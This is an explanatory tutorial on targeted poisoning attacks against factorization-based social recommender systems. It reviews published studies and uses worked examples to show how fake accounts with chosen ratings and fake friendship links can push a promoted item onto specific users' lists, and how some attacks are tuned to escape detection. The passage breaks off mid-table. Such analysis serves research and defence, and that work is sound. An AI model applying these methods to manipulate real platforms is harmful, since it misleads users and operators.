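# Targeted poisoning attacks on factorization-based social recommender systems

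## What is a social recommender system, and how can fake data change it?

A recommender system predicts which items, such as films, books or products, a person will like and shows that person the most promising ones. A social recommender system bases its predictions on both users' ratings and the links between users. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are friends on a film site, where they rate what they watch from 1 to 5. A producer wants the site to show his new film to these three in particular. He cannot access the site's software, but if he controls accounts that rate films and have friends on the site, the site will learn from them as it does from any other account. Adding false data to what a system learns from in order to change its outputs is called a poisoning attack. How well the producer's attack works depends on what the site computes from ratings and friendships.

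### Ratings, factors and scores

The site keeps its ratings in a table with one row per user and one column per film. For the three friends it might look like this, with a dash where someone has not rated a film:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | New film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | – | 1 | – |
| Ben | 4 | – | – | 1 | – |
| Chloe | – | 2 | 5 | – | – |

Real tables have far more gaps. Campana and Delmastro (2023) report in *Recommender Systems for Online and Mobile Social Networks* that generally more than 99 per cent of the cells are empty in commercial systems. For example, a copy of film data from around 2010 from Douban, a Chinese review site, holds 16.8 million ratings of 58,541 films by 129,490 users, which fill about 0.2 per cent of the cells.

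Matrix factorization is a standard way to fill the gaps in the ratings table. It approximates the table by the product of two much smaller ones, which give each user and each item a short vector of the same length, called the user factor and the item factor. The predicted score is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their component-by-component products. Campana and Delmastro explain the components as genres. In their toy example of three readers and three books, a reader's vector records how much she likes each genre, and a book's vector records how far it belongs to each. This interpretation is helpful, but training only fits the numbers to the known ratings, so a component need not match anything a person would recognise.

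Suppose a few other users have rated the new film, and training has produced the factors (2.0, 0.5) for Ana, (1.6, 0.8) for Film 3 and (1.0, 1.2) for the new film. Ana's predicted score is then 2.0 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.6 for Film 3 and 2.6 for the new film. The site ranks the films Ana has not rated and shows her the *N* with the highest scores. If *N* = 1, she sees Film 3. The producer only needs the new film to outscore the last film on Ana's list, and a change in any one of Ana's factor, the new film's factor or a rival film's factor could do this.

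The factors are computed by optimization. Alshbanat, Benhidour and Kerrache (2024), in *A Survey of Latent Factor Models in Recommender Systems*, give an example with three users, three items and seven of the nine ratings known. The computer starts from random vectors, measures the squared error on the seven ratings, shifts every vector slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until the vectors settle. The final vectors predict 3.83 and 1.51 for the two missing ratings. This procedure, gradient descent, finds a local minimum that need not be the best one, so a different random start can yield different vectors and somewhat different predictions. In attack experiments, some of the change in a recommendation list between two training runs may therefore have nothing to do with the attacker.

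### What a friendship adds

So far the friendships have played no part. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems with Social Regularization*, brought them in by adding a term to the training. In 2019 Hu, Guo and colleagues, in *Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Social Recommender Systems*, took over the resulting model as the one to attack. In their form of it, training looks for the user factors $u_i$ and item factors $v_j$ that minimize

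$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} I_{ij}\,(r_{ij}-u_i^{\top}v_j)^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{f\in F_i} g_{if}\,\lVert u_i-u_f\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert u_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert v_j\rVert^2 .$$

The opening term is the squared rating error. The switch $I_{ij}$ is 1 where user *i* has rated item *j* and 0 elsewhere, so only existing ratings count. Next comes the social regularization. For every user *i* and every friend *f* in the set $F_i$, it takes the squared distance between the two user factors and multiplies it by a similarity weight $g_{if}$ and by an overall strength β. Friends whose factors lie far apart make the total larger, so training pulls them together. The terms with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are size penalties. Without them, training could match a handful of ratings exactly with very long vectors that predict badly everywhere else,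 which statisticians call overfitting. (Ma and colleagues put a factor of one half before the rating error and the social term, which affects only the scale of the two λs.)

Two properties of the social term matter for attacks. First, because distance is symmetric, the penalty acts on both users in a link, whether or not both agreed to it. A Facebook friendship needs both people's agreement, but a user of Epinions, a consumer review site, could put someone on a trust list without asking. The gradient that Ma and colleagues derive for a user's factor includes one sum over the people she links to and another over the people who link to her. Second, the penalty also affects users who are only indirectly linked. If Ana is friends with Ben and Ben is friends with Dario, drawing each pair of friends together also draws Ana towards Dario, even if they have never met.

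The strength β sets how much social links affect training. As Ma and colleagues raised it from one millionth to 1, the prediction error on both of their datasets fell and then rose. They chose 0.001 for Douban and 0.01 for Epinions. Compared with factorization without links, their best variant then cut the mean absolute error from 0.5693 to 0.5543 on Douban, training on 80 per cent of the ratings, and from 0.8651 to 0.8256 on Epinions, training on 90 per cent. These are modest gains on a five-point scale. An operator who set β to zero would lose them but would also keep fake friendships, though not fake ratings, from affecting the model, since training would no longer use links.

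### The similarity weight

A person may have hundreds of friends on a social network, and it would be odd if they all shared her taste in films. This was the reason Ma and colleagues gave for weighting each friendship by how alike the two people's ratings are. The weight in the attack study is the cosine of the two rating vectors:

$$g_{if}=\frac{r_i\cdot r_f}{\lVert r_i\rVert\,\lVert r_f\rVert}.$$

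Here $r_i$ is user *i*'s row of the table, with a zero for every unrated item. Ratings are never negative, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. Over the first four films, Ana's row is (5, 3, 0, 1) and Ben's is (4, 0, 0, 1). Their inner product is 20 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 21, their lengths are √35 and √17, and the weight is 21 / 24.39, or about 0.86. The new film adds a zero to both rows, so the weight stays the same.

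The original definition, by Ma and colleagues, computes the cosine only over items that both people have rated. Ana and Ben have both rated Films 1 and 4, so their vectors shorten to (5, 1) and (4, 1), and the weight rises to 0.999. When two people have rated only one film in common, this formula always gives exactly 1, even if one person gave the film 5 and the other gave it 1. The version in Hu and colleagues lowers the weight for every film that only one of the two has rated, so a high weight requires a broader overlap. Results about attacks under one definition may not hold under the other.

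A control experiment in the same 2011 paper suggests that the weight contributes little to accuracy. The error on Douban was 0.5548 with cosine weights, 0.5579 with every weight set to 1, and 0.5592 with random weights. An attacker has more reason to care about the weight than these small differences suggest, because whoever controls an account chooses its ratings, and those ratings help set the weight of its friendships.

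### Other models, and users with few ratings

Social regularization is one design among several. SoRec, which Ma and co-authors published in 2008, factorizes the table of links alongside the table of ratings and makes the two share their user factors, so a user's vector has to account for both what she rates and whom she trusts. *A Matrix Factorization Technique with Trust Propagation for Recommendation in Social Networks* (Jamali and Ester, 2010) introduced SocialMF, in which training pulls each user factor towards the plain average of the neighbours' factors, regardless of how similar their ratings are. *TrustSVD* (Guo, Zhang and Yorke-Smith, 2015) puts the links into the prediction formula itself. Every user has an additional vector for the role of being trusted, and Ana's score for a film includes the inner product of the film's factor with the sum of those vectors over the people she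 trusts, divided by the square root of their number. Only links from Ana, not links to her, therefore enter her formula and change her score directly.

All of these designs are meant to help people who have rated little. Consider a newcomer with no ratings. Without links, the only term of the objective that involves her factor is the size penalty, which shrinks the factor to zero, and then every film has the same predicted score of zero. Give her one mutual friendship of weight 1 and hold the friend's factor fixed. The best value for her own factor becomes

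$$u_{\text{new}}=\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+\lambda_1}\,u_{\text{friend}},$$

which, at the strengths that Ma and colleagues used for Epinions, is about nine tenths of the friend's factor. She inherits the friend's taste almost whole.

The measurements mostly support this for SocialMF. Of roughly a million users in the data that Jamali and Ester collected from Flixster, a film site, only 150,000 had rated anything, while 980,000 had at least one friend. For users with fewer than five ratings, SocialMF had a root mean squared error of 1.057, 13 per cent lower than plain factorization's 1.213. Over all users, the error was about 6 per cent lower. The pattern was the same on Epinions. Nobody can check predictions this way for users with no ratings, because there is no held-back rating to compare them with.

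The case is weaker for social regularization, perhaps partly because of the cosine. A newcomer with no ratings has a row of zeros, for which the cosine is undefined, so the weight of 1 in the calculation above would have to come from somewhere else. Guo and colleagues compared the methods on FilmTrust, a small film-rating dataset with trust links. Over all users, social regularization had a lower root mean squared error than plain factorization, 0.878 against 0.949. Among users with fewer than five ratings, its error was higher, 1.104 against 1.079. These figures are for factors of length 5, and the order is the same at length 10. Their description of the method fits another variant in the 2011 paper, which pulls a user towards the average of her friends, so the pairwise version might not do equally badly.

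FilmTrust may also be a poor dataset for measuring the benefit of links. Guo and colleagues found that the average correlation between a user's ratings and those of her trusted neighbours was only 0.183 on FilmTrust, compared with 0.446 on Epinions. SVD++, a strong method that ignores links, also beat every earlier social method they ran on FilmTrust. Links can still influence a model whether or not they carry much information about taste.

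### Fake accounts and what the attacker knows

A fake account is one more row in the training data. Its ratings add to the rating error and so affect the factors of the items it rates, while its links add to the social term and affect the factors of the users it links to. Older papers call the use of fake rating profiles "shilling", after the person in a crowd who poses as a satisfied customer. Security researchers use the term "Sybil attack" when one party runs many accounts that pass for separate people. Such accounts are also a known problem on social networks outside recommendation; Hu and colleagues mention cyberbullying, election disruption and financial market manipulation.

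What an attacker can achieve also depends on what he knows. In the white-box setting, he knows the algorithm and has the data. Hu and colleagues assume this, arguing that ratings and social links are often public and that an attacker could collect them. The assumption is generous, because to calculate the effect of a fake rating exactly, the attacker would also need the site's values for β and the size penalties. In the black-box setting, he can only observe outputs, such as the lists the site shows. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, place a gray-box setting between the two, where the attacker has partial access. They describe a common way to work around missing knowledge, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on whatever data he can get, plans the attack on it, and hopes that the result carries over to the real system. White-box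 experiments are best read as showing how much damage an attack could do under conditions that favour the attacker.

Research on poisoning recommender systems is older than social recommendation. Wang and colleagues trace it to a 2002 paper by O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre on promoting items in collaborative filtering, the family of methods that predicts one user's taste from other users' ratings. Burke, Mobasher and Bhaumik followed in 2005 with shilling attacks that required only limited knowledge. In these early attacks, the researcher fixed a pattern for the fake profiles in advance and measured its effect. A defender who worked out the pattern could search for it. In later work, the attacker treats the fake data as unknowns and solves for the values that best serve his goal. Li and colleagues did this for matrix factorization in 2016, and Fang and colleagues for graph-based recommenders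 in 2018. The attacks that Hu and colleagues surveyed in 2019 still injected only ratings, so they developed one that solves for fake ratings and fake links together.

### Notation

The notation below follows Hu and colleagues, except that *u* and *v* denote the factors both during and after training.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $m$, $n$ | number of genuine users, number of items |
| $r_{ij}$, $r_i$ | rating of item *j* by user *i* (0 if there is none); user *i*'s whole row of ratings |
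| $I_{ij}$ | 1 if user *i* has rated item *j*, otherwise 0 |
| $u_i$, $v_j$ | user factor, item factor |
| $\hat r_{ij}=u_i^{\top}v_j$ | predicted score of item *j* for user *i* |
| $e_{if}$, $F_i$ | 1 if users *i* and *f* are friends, otherwise 0; the set of user *i*'s friends |
| $g_{if}$ | similarity weight, the cosine of $r_i$ and $r_f$ |
| $\beta$ | strength of the social regularization |
| $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ | strengths of the size penalties |
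| $N$, $A_k$ | length of the recommendation list; the list for user *k* |
| $t$, $K$ | the promoted item; the set of target users |
| $s$, $m_s$ | a fake account; the number of fake accounts |
| $n_r$, $n_e$ | most items a fake account may rate; most links it may have |

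## How does promoting an item to chosen users differ from attacking the whole system?

A film producer running a targeted attack may want his film on three people's lists and not care what the site shows anyone else. Researchers who first computed the best fake data for attacking matrix factorization gave the attacker wider aims. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) wrote those aims as formulas in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, and Hu and colleagues defined the targeted attack by contrast with them.

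### Aims that cover every user

Li and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who also knows the algorithm's settings. He adds a limited number of fake accounts, each of which may rate a limited number of items, and he looks for the ratings that maximize a utility, a number for how well the outcome serves him. In an availability attack he wants to make the system useless to everybody. The utility is then the total squared change in the predictions for all pairs of user and item without a rating:

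$$R^{\text{av}}=\sum_{(i,j):\,I_{ij}=0}(\hat r_{ij}-\bar r_{ij})^2 ,$$

where $\bar r_{ij}$ is the prediction without the attack. Change in either direction counts, so a prediction that happens to move closer to the user's real taste adds as much as one that moves away from it.

In an integrity attack he wants to raise or lower the scores of particular items:

$$R^{\text{in}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j\in J}w_j\,\hat r_{ij}.$$

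Here *J* is the set of items that interest the attacker, and the weight $w_j$ is positive for an item he promotes and negative for one he demotes. Users have no weights, so raising the film's score by one point for Ana counts as much as raising it by one point for a stranger who would never watch it.

An attacker can also combine the two aims by maximizing $\mu_1R^{\text{av}}+\mu_2R^{\text{in}}$. If $\mu_1$ is negative, the attacker promotes the item while changing the predictions as little as possible, which makes the attack harder for the operator to notice. Li and colleagues call this leaving a "light trace".

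They tested these utilities on a version of the MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. They kept only users with at least 20 ratings, shifted the scale to run from −2 to 2, and picked one film at random from those with an average predicted rating of about 0.8. They compared three ways of filling in the fake profiles. The uniform attack used random films and ratings. The gradient attack also used random films but computed the ratings that maximize the utility. The sampling attack computed its ratings too, but pulled them towards the mean and spread of real users' ratings for each film.

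Both computed attacks changed predictions more than the uniform attack did, and the gradient attack was slightly more effective than the sampling attack. When the attacker also tried to demote the chosen film, overall disruption fell only a little. A smaller test with 1,000 users and 1,700 films, using a different method of completing the table, gave similar results. The study's error measure, like the availability utility, compares predictions before and after the attack, so it does not show how much accuracy real users would have lost.

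The light-trace runs used $\mu_1=-1$, $\mu_2=1$ and a weight of 2 on the promoted film. For a user who has not rated that film, a rise of δ in its prediction adds 2δ to the utility but also subtracts δ², because the penalty on changed predictions includes the promoted film's own. The net gain, 2δ − δ², is largest at δ = 1, which would take a film from 0.8 to 1.8, close to the top of the scale. With these settings, the penalty barely limits the promotion itself and falls mainly on side effects for other films, where no gain offsets it.

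The sampling attack gives up some strength to look more like real behaviour. Real users favour popular films rather than choosing at random, so a statistical test comparing which films fake and real users had rated distinguished the gradient attack's fake users from real ones (p < 0.05). The same test found no significant difference for the sampling attack (p > 0.7). This is limited evidence of disguise, because it comes from one test and Li and colleagues chose the attack's main setting by looking at how it affected the p-value. A detector that examined something else, such as the combinations of films in a profile, might still separate the two groups.

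### Counting only the target users

Hu and colleagues change the attacker's objective to count successes only among the target users in *K*. The attack succeeds with target user *k* if the promoted item *t* enters that user's list $A_k$ of *N* recommendations.

The two aims can favour different attacks. Suppose each of the site's 1,000 users sees a list of one film, and the new film trails the listed film by 1.0 point for every user, as it does for Ana. With a weight of 1, a broad attack that raises the new film's score by 0.1 for everyone adds 100 to the integrity utility but puts the film on no lists. A narrow attack that raises the score by 1.1 for only Ana, Ben and Chloe adds 3.3 but puts the film on all three lists that the producer cares about.

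### A smooth stand-in for entering the list

Entering a list is an all-or-nothing event, which makes it awkward to optimize. If the new film is 1.0 point short and a slightly different fake rating makes it 0.9 short, Ana's list stays the same, and an attacker who looks only at the list learns nothing about whether the change helped. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the event with the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney loss, which changes gradually:

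$$L_k=\sum_{j\in A_k}\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\hat r_{kj}-\hat r_{kt})/b\big)} .$$

Each term compares the promoted item with one item on the list. It is near 1 if the listed item is far ahead, one half if the two are level, and near 0 if the promoted item is far ahead. The attacker minimizes the sum of $L_k$ over the target users. The width *b* sets how sharply each term drops around a tie; Hu and colleagues leave it out, which amounts to *b* = 1. For Ana, with Film 3 as the one film on her list before the attack, the loss takes these values:

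| Film 3's lead over the new film | Does the new film take its place? | Loss, *b* = 1 | Loss, *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | no | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | no | 0.525 | 0.731 |
| −0.1 | yes | 0.475 | 0.269 |

At *b* = 1, moving the film from 0.1 behind to 0.1 ahead lowers the loss by only 0.05, whereas moving it from 1.0 behind to 0.1 behind lowers it by 0.21. Minimizing the loss can therefore favor an attack that reaches fewer users. Suppose the new film trails by 1.0 for both Ana and Ben. One attack puts it 0.1 ahead for Ana and does nothing for Ben, for a total loss of 0.475 + 0.731 = 1.206. Another brings it to 0.1 behind for both, for a lower total of 1.050, although it reaches neither user. At *b* = 0.1 the totals are 1.269 and 1.462, so the attack that reaches Ana correctly has the lower loss.

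A narrow width also makes the loss harder to minimize when the attacker starts far behind. At a gap of 1.0, the slope of the loss is about 0.2 for *b* = 1 but less than 0.0005 for *b* = 0.1, which leaves the attacker almost no gradient to follow. The width therefore has to be small enough for the loss to match the goal closely, but large enough for the loss to be easy to minimize.

For this loss, Hu and colleagues cite *Supervised Random Walks* (Backstrom and Leskovec, 2010), which used it to predict which people in a network will connect next, on data from Facebook and from physicists' co-authorships. As *b* approaches zero, the loss counts the pairs in the wrong order. Backstrom and Leskovec also tried two more common loss functions. Training reduced all three, but the rankings improved much only with the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney loss. This is decent evidence that the loss suits ranking problems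 in general. It still differs a little from the attacker's goal, even when *b* is tiny. To get onto a list of ten films, the promoted film has to beat only the last one, but the loss continues to fall as the film climbs towards the top.

### Three differences from an integrity attack

Apart from the loss, a targeted attack is an integrity attack with weights on users. Give each user *i* a weight $c_i$ and let the attacker maximize

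$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\,\hat r_{it}.$$

If every $c_i$ is 1, this is the integrity utility for a single promoted item. Setting $c_i$ to 1 for target users and 0 for everyone else counts only the target users, and replacing the predicted score $\hat r_{it}$ with $-L_i$ then gives the objective of Hu and colleagues. So the attacks differ in which users the attacker counts and how he scores the result. They also differ in what he may do, since Li and colleagues allow only fake ratings, while Hu and colleagues also allow fake links.

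These choices are independent. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018) measured success by whether the promoted item entered the list, and they used the same loss, with a width of 0.01. But they summed the loss over every genuine user who had not rated the item, and they let the attacker add only fake ratings. Researchers have also used fake links in untargeted attacks, so fake links alone do not make an attack targeted.

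The objective of Hu and colleagues gives zero weight to effects on users outside the target group. An attack that puts the new film on all 1,000 lists therefore scores the same as one that reaches only the producer's three target users. To confine the change to those three, an attacker would need to add a penalty for disturbing everyone else, much like the negative $\mu_1$ of the light-trace attack.

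### Other uses of the same words

General computer security classifies attacks differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, defines an integrity violation as any interference that makes a system produce the predictions an attacker wants. Targeted poisoning is one kind, and it changes the outputs for a small number of chosen samples. By these definitions, promoting a film to everyone and promoting it to three people are both integrity violations. The closest match to an attack on a group of users is subpopulation poisoning, which affects all samples that share certain features or lie close together in the model's internal representation.

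The meaning of "targeted attack" also varies within research on recommenders. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "target attack", but its target users are all users who have not rated the promoted item. Hu and colleagues would call that an integrity attack. A claim that "targeted attacks" succeed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the target was an item or a group of people.

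### An earlier way to aim: the segment attack

Promoting an item to a particular audience is an older idea than the attack on social recommenders. In 2005 Mobasher, Burke and colleagues proposed the segmented attack, which uses only ratings, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*. They started from an attack on a single person, in which fake profiles give top ratings to the promoted item and to that person's favourite items. They considered this impractical because the attacker must know what the person likes, and it is much easier to find out what a whole audience likes. For example, the author of a children's fantasy book would rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books. Her fake profiles would give the highest rating to her own book and to a few books that fantasy fans love, and the lowest rating to the other books in the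 profiles.

The attack exploits item-based collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating for a book from her ratings of books with similar rating patterns. The fake profiles make the promoted book's rating pattern resemble those of the fans' favourites, so anyone who rated the favourites highly also gets a high prediction for the promoted book.

In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues tested an attack aimed at a chosen segment of users, using a MovieLens dataset with 943 users and 1,682 films. The targeted users had given 4 or 5 to at least three of five horror films (*Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*). The attack promoted 50 different films, one at a time, with about ten fake profiles each. Averaged over all users, the effect was unremarkable. Among the horror fans, the promoted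 film's predicted rating rose by about 0.6 on a five-point scale in the item-based system, and by more in a user-based system, which predicts from the ratings of similar people. The average rating was 3.6, so an average film could rise by at most 1.4. The same group's later overview, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), concluded from simulations that user-based and item-based systems are both highly vulnerable to particular attacks.

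Fake ratings let an attacker target users who share a taste, but not one particular user. If Ana and a thousand strangers love the same horror films, a segment attack on Ana also targets the strangers, and it will probably miss Ben if he prefers comedies. Later attacks on clusters of users in matrix factorization also target groups with similar preferences. A fake link, by contrast, connects to a particular account whatever its owner likes, so it suits a producer whose three target users are friends but have little else in common.

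### How to measure success

Studies of these attacks report three main measures. Prediction shift is the promoted item's predicted score after the attack minus its score before, averaged over users. Hit ratio is the share of users who have the item on their list of *N* recommendations. Attack success rate, as Hu and colleagues use it for a group, is the same share among the target users only. The broad and narrow attacks on the site with 1,000 users score very differently on them, as does a misdirected attack that raises the film by 1.1 for 200 people other than Ana, Ben and Chloe:

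| Attack | Prediction shift, all users | Hit ratio, all users | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for all 1,000 users | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 for the three target users | 0.0033 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 1.1 for 200 other users | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0 |

The misdirected attack scores best on both system-wide measures but is of no use to the producer. The narrow attack fully achieves the producer's goal but, like the segment attack, barely changes an average over all users, so an operator who monitors only such averages could easily miss it.

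Hit ratios can also mislead when a study reports them as multiples. Fang and colleagues found that their optimized attack raised the hit ratio of unpopular items about 580-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.0576, on a dataset of Amazon video ratings when the fake accounts numbered 1 per cent of the genuine ones. The multiple is large mostly because the starting value was tiny. Only about 6 per cent of users (290 of 5,073) would see the item, though that is still a real gain for a seller. A much simpler attack, in which fake accounts rate randomly chosen items close to those items' averages, reached 0.0323. On MovieLens, the optimized attack of the same relative size reached only 0.0042, or about four of 943 users.

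An attack's advantage over its rivals also depends on the length of the recommendation list. On MovieLens, with randomly chosen items to promote and fake accounts increased to 3 per cent of the number of genuine ones, Fang and colleagues' attack had a hit ratio of 0.0066 for lists of five, over nine times that of the best rival attack. For lists of twenty, its hit ratio was 0.0243, only about twice that of the best rival. The gap narrows because longer lists are easier to enter, even for weaker attacks.

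Attack success rates also need a baseline. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues tried to promote items to a single user at a time and defined the success rate as the share of attempts that succeeded. For each user, they promoted the 100 items with the highest predicted scores, one by one. Ten of these were already on the user's ten-item recommendation list, so the success rate was 0.1 before they added any fake ratings, and only the increase above 0.1 can be due to the attack.

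## How does fake data reach a chosen user's predicted score?

Ana's predicted score for the new film is the inner product of her factor and the film's factor. Fake data can therefore raise the score by changing the film's factor (the item route) or hers (the user route). In plain matrix factorization, fake ratings work almost entirely through the item route. Social links make the user route possible. The difference matters to an attacker with chosen targets because the film's factor is used in everyone's score for the film, while Ana's factor is used only in her own scores.

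### The item route

When training ends, each factor is the best one given all the others. Without links, this means that

$$u_i=\Big(\sum_{j:\,I_{ij}=1}v_jv_j^{\top}+\lambda_1\mathrm{Id}\Big)^{-1}\sum_{j:\,I_{ij}=1}r_{ij}v_j,\qquad v_t=\Big(\sum_{i:\,I_{it}=1}u_iu_i^{\top}+\lambda_2\mathrm{Id}\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i:\,I_{it}=1}r_{it}u_i,$$

where Id is the identity matrix. The sums for Ana's factor run over the films she has rated, and a fake account cannot add a rating to her row. The sums for the new film's factor run over everyone who has rated it, including fake accounts.

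Li and colleagues differentiated these conditions to find the effect of a fake rating. The derivative of a real user's factor is zero, and the derivative of the rated item's factor is the inverse matrix above multiplied by the fake account's factor. The fake account's other ratings therefore matter because they determine its factor, which determines the direction in which the item's factor moves.

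The zero is an approximation because the derivative treats the item factors as fixed. If fake accounts also rate films that Ana has rated, those films' factors shift, and full training then adjusts Ana's factor. The adjustment should usually be small, since her factor depends on all the films she has rated.

*Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) explains the item route in terms of paths. A three-step path leads from Ana to a film she liked, then to another user who liked it, then to the promoted film. The more such paths connect a user to an item, the higher the score that factorization predicts. The rank correlation between the two was 0.9998, which is so high that it probably describes averages over groups of user-item pairs. A fake account that likes both films adds a path for Ana, but it also adds one for every other user who liked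 the first film.

### An experiment with clusters of users

Shams and Leith (2024), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, separately measured the effects of fake data on user factors and item factors. They used the MovieLens ratings of 943 users and a dense part of a Goodreads book dataset, with 1,000 users and 1,682 books. They computed factors of length 10 and grouped users with similar factors into four clusters.

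They then generated artificial users, usually 250 per cluster, whose ratings followed their cluster's pattern. This let them choose how many genuine ratings the promoted item had and which clusters those ratings came from. Their recommender predicts ratings from each cluster's average factor, so all users in a cluster get the same predictions.

The attack used only ratings. Each fake account rated the promoted item 5 and imitated the target cluster's ratings of other items, mainly items that this cluster liked more than other clusters did. The attacker had to know each cluster's average rating of every item, but not the algorithm's settings. At least 90 per cent of the fake accounts ended up in the target cluster. Shams and Leith measured what fraction of the gap between the old predicted rating and 5 the attack closed, averaged over 50 generated datasets.

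In one set of runs, Shams and Leith kept the item factors fixed and updated the user factors. As the formula implies, the real users' factors did not change. Only the cluster's average moved, because the fake accounts now counted as members. Even with two fake accounts for every real user in the cluster, the attack covered less than 30 per cent of the distance. The promoted item never reached a predicted rating of 4, the level they counted as a recommendation. A recommender that gives each user separate predictions would not show even this small effect.

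In the other runs, the user factors stayed fixed and the item factors were updated. Adding 100 fake accounts, about a tenth of the number of real users, raised the predicted score of an item with five genuine ratings to at least 4. On a larger MovieLens dataset, the attack moved the score about 90 per cent of the way to 5. Enlarging the target cluster from 250 to 1,000 real users made almost no difference, because an item's factor is calculated only from users who have rated it.

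The attack also raised the item's predicted rating in the other three clusters. Shams and Leith published the cluster factors and the change in the item factor for MovieLens. Multiplying them shows that the predicted rating rose by about 2.2 points in the target cluster and by 1.4 to 1.5 points in each of the others. The cluster factors are similar, with seven of the ten components having the same sign in all four clusters.

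This result contradicts Shams and Leith's conclusion that a simple attack can target a cluster "precisely". They themselves write of the result that the attack "fails to be focused on the target cluster". Its effect still leaked outside the cluster when they updated both sets of factors until training converged, and when they replaced the plain factorization with either of two neural-network models.

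### Which genuine ratings protect an item

Genuine ratings make an item's factor harder to move, especially when they come from the target cluster. Against 100 fake ratings, 175 genuine ratings from that cluster were enough to keep the item's predicted score below 4. When the genuine ratings came from the three other clusters instead, the attack still raised the score to at least 4, even with 250 ratings from each.

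The reason lies in the inverse matrix in the formula for $v_t$. Write $A$ for the matrix before inversion, summed over the genuine raters, and $u$ for the factor that the target cluster's users share. If the fake accounts imitate the cluster perfectly, they move the item factor in the direction $A^{-1}u$. After *N* further genuine ratings from the target cluster, this vector becomes

$$\frac{A^{-1}u}{1+N\,u^{\top}A^{-1}u},$$

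which shrinks to zero as *N* grows. Shams and Leith prove that ratings from another cluster carry no such guarantee. A rating ties down the item's score for people like the rater, but leaves it free to move in directions where the target users differ from them.

A model with two factors shows the difference. Let the target cluster have the factor (1, 1), let another cluster have (1, 0), and set $\lambda_2$ to 1. Ten fake accounts with the target cluster's factor rate a film 5, while every genuine rating is 1:

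| Genuine ratings of the film | Target cluster's score, before and after | Other cluster's score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 → 4.76 | 0 → 2.38 |
| 100 from the target cluster | 1.00 → 1.36 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| 100 from the other cluster | 0.99 → 4.64 | 0.99 → 1.03 |

When the film has 100 ratings from the other cluster, the attack can barely change its first component. The other cluster's predicted score depends only on that component, so it stays nearly the same, but the attack can still raise the second component. The attack is therefore most selective when everyone except the target users has already rated the film.

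The same pattern holds for MovieLens. When an item has five genuine ratings from each of the other three clusters and none from the target cluster, the published factors imply that predicted scores rise by about 2.7 points for the target cluster and only 0.1 to 0.2 for the others. An attack through the item can therefore be selective, but this depends on the item's rating history, which the attacker does not control.

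The analysis probably understates how much protection outsiders' ratings give. It assigns the same factor to everyone in a cluster, so ratings from three other clusters can constrain at most three of the ten directions. Real people within a cluster differ, so ratings from a large, varied audience would constrain more.

A sudden shift in an item's factor may also reveal an attack, an idea Shams and Leith developed in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023).

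### The user route

With social regularization, the condition for a user's factor includes her friends' factors:

$$u_i=\Big(\sum_{j:\,I_{ij}=1}v_jv_j^{\top}+\big(\lambda_1+2\beta\sum_{f\in F_i}g_{if}\big)\mathrm{Id}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{j:\,I_{ij}=1}r_{ij}v_j+2\beta\sum_{f\in F_i}g_{if}u_f\Big).$$

This rearranges the condition that Hu and colleagues derived. The 2 appears because training counts each mutual friendship twice, once from each side. A fake friend enters the sums just as a genuine one does, with a pull of 2β times the similarity weight. The formula for an item's factor contains no links, so a fake link affects item factors only through the user factors it changes. Fake ratings move item factors and also help set the weight of the fake account's links, so the attacker has to choose ratings and links together.

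In a small example, the target user is Eva and there are four films. Films A and B have the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the promoted film *t* has (0, 1), and a rival film *c* has (0.5, 0). Eva gave A a rating of 4 and B a rating of 1. The parameter $\lambda_1$ is 1 and β is 0.5, so 2β is 1. The item factors and the fake account's factor stay fixed. Each film's factor has only one non-zero component, so each component of Eva's factor can be computed separately.

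Without links, Eva's factor is (4/2, 1/2) = (2, 0.5). Her predicted score is 0.5 for *t* and 1.0 for *c*, so a one-film list shows *c*.

Now link her to a fake account that has rated A 4, B 5 and *t* 5. Its own ratings give it the factor (4/2, 10/3) = (2, 3.33). The cosine of the two rating vectors is

$$g=\frac{4\cdot4+1\cdot5}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{66}}=0.63 .$$

The second component of Eva's factor becomes

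$$\frac{1+0.63\times3.33}{1+1+0.63}=1.18 .$$

Her first component stays at 2 because the fake account has the same value there. Her score for *t* therefore rises to 1.18, passing her score for *c*, which stays at 1.0.

### Why a link needs shared ratings

Other choices of fake ratings give different results, even though the link is the same:

| Films the fake account rates | Similarity weight | Fake account's factor | Eva's score for *t* | Does *t* pass *c*? |
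|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 0 | (0, 2.5) | 0.50 | no |
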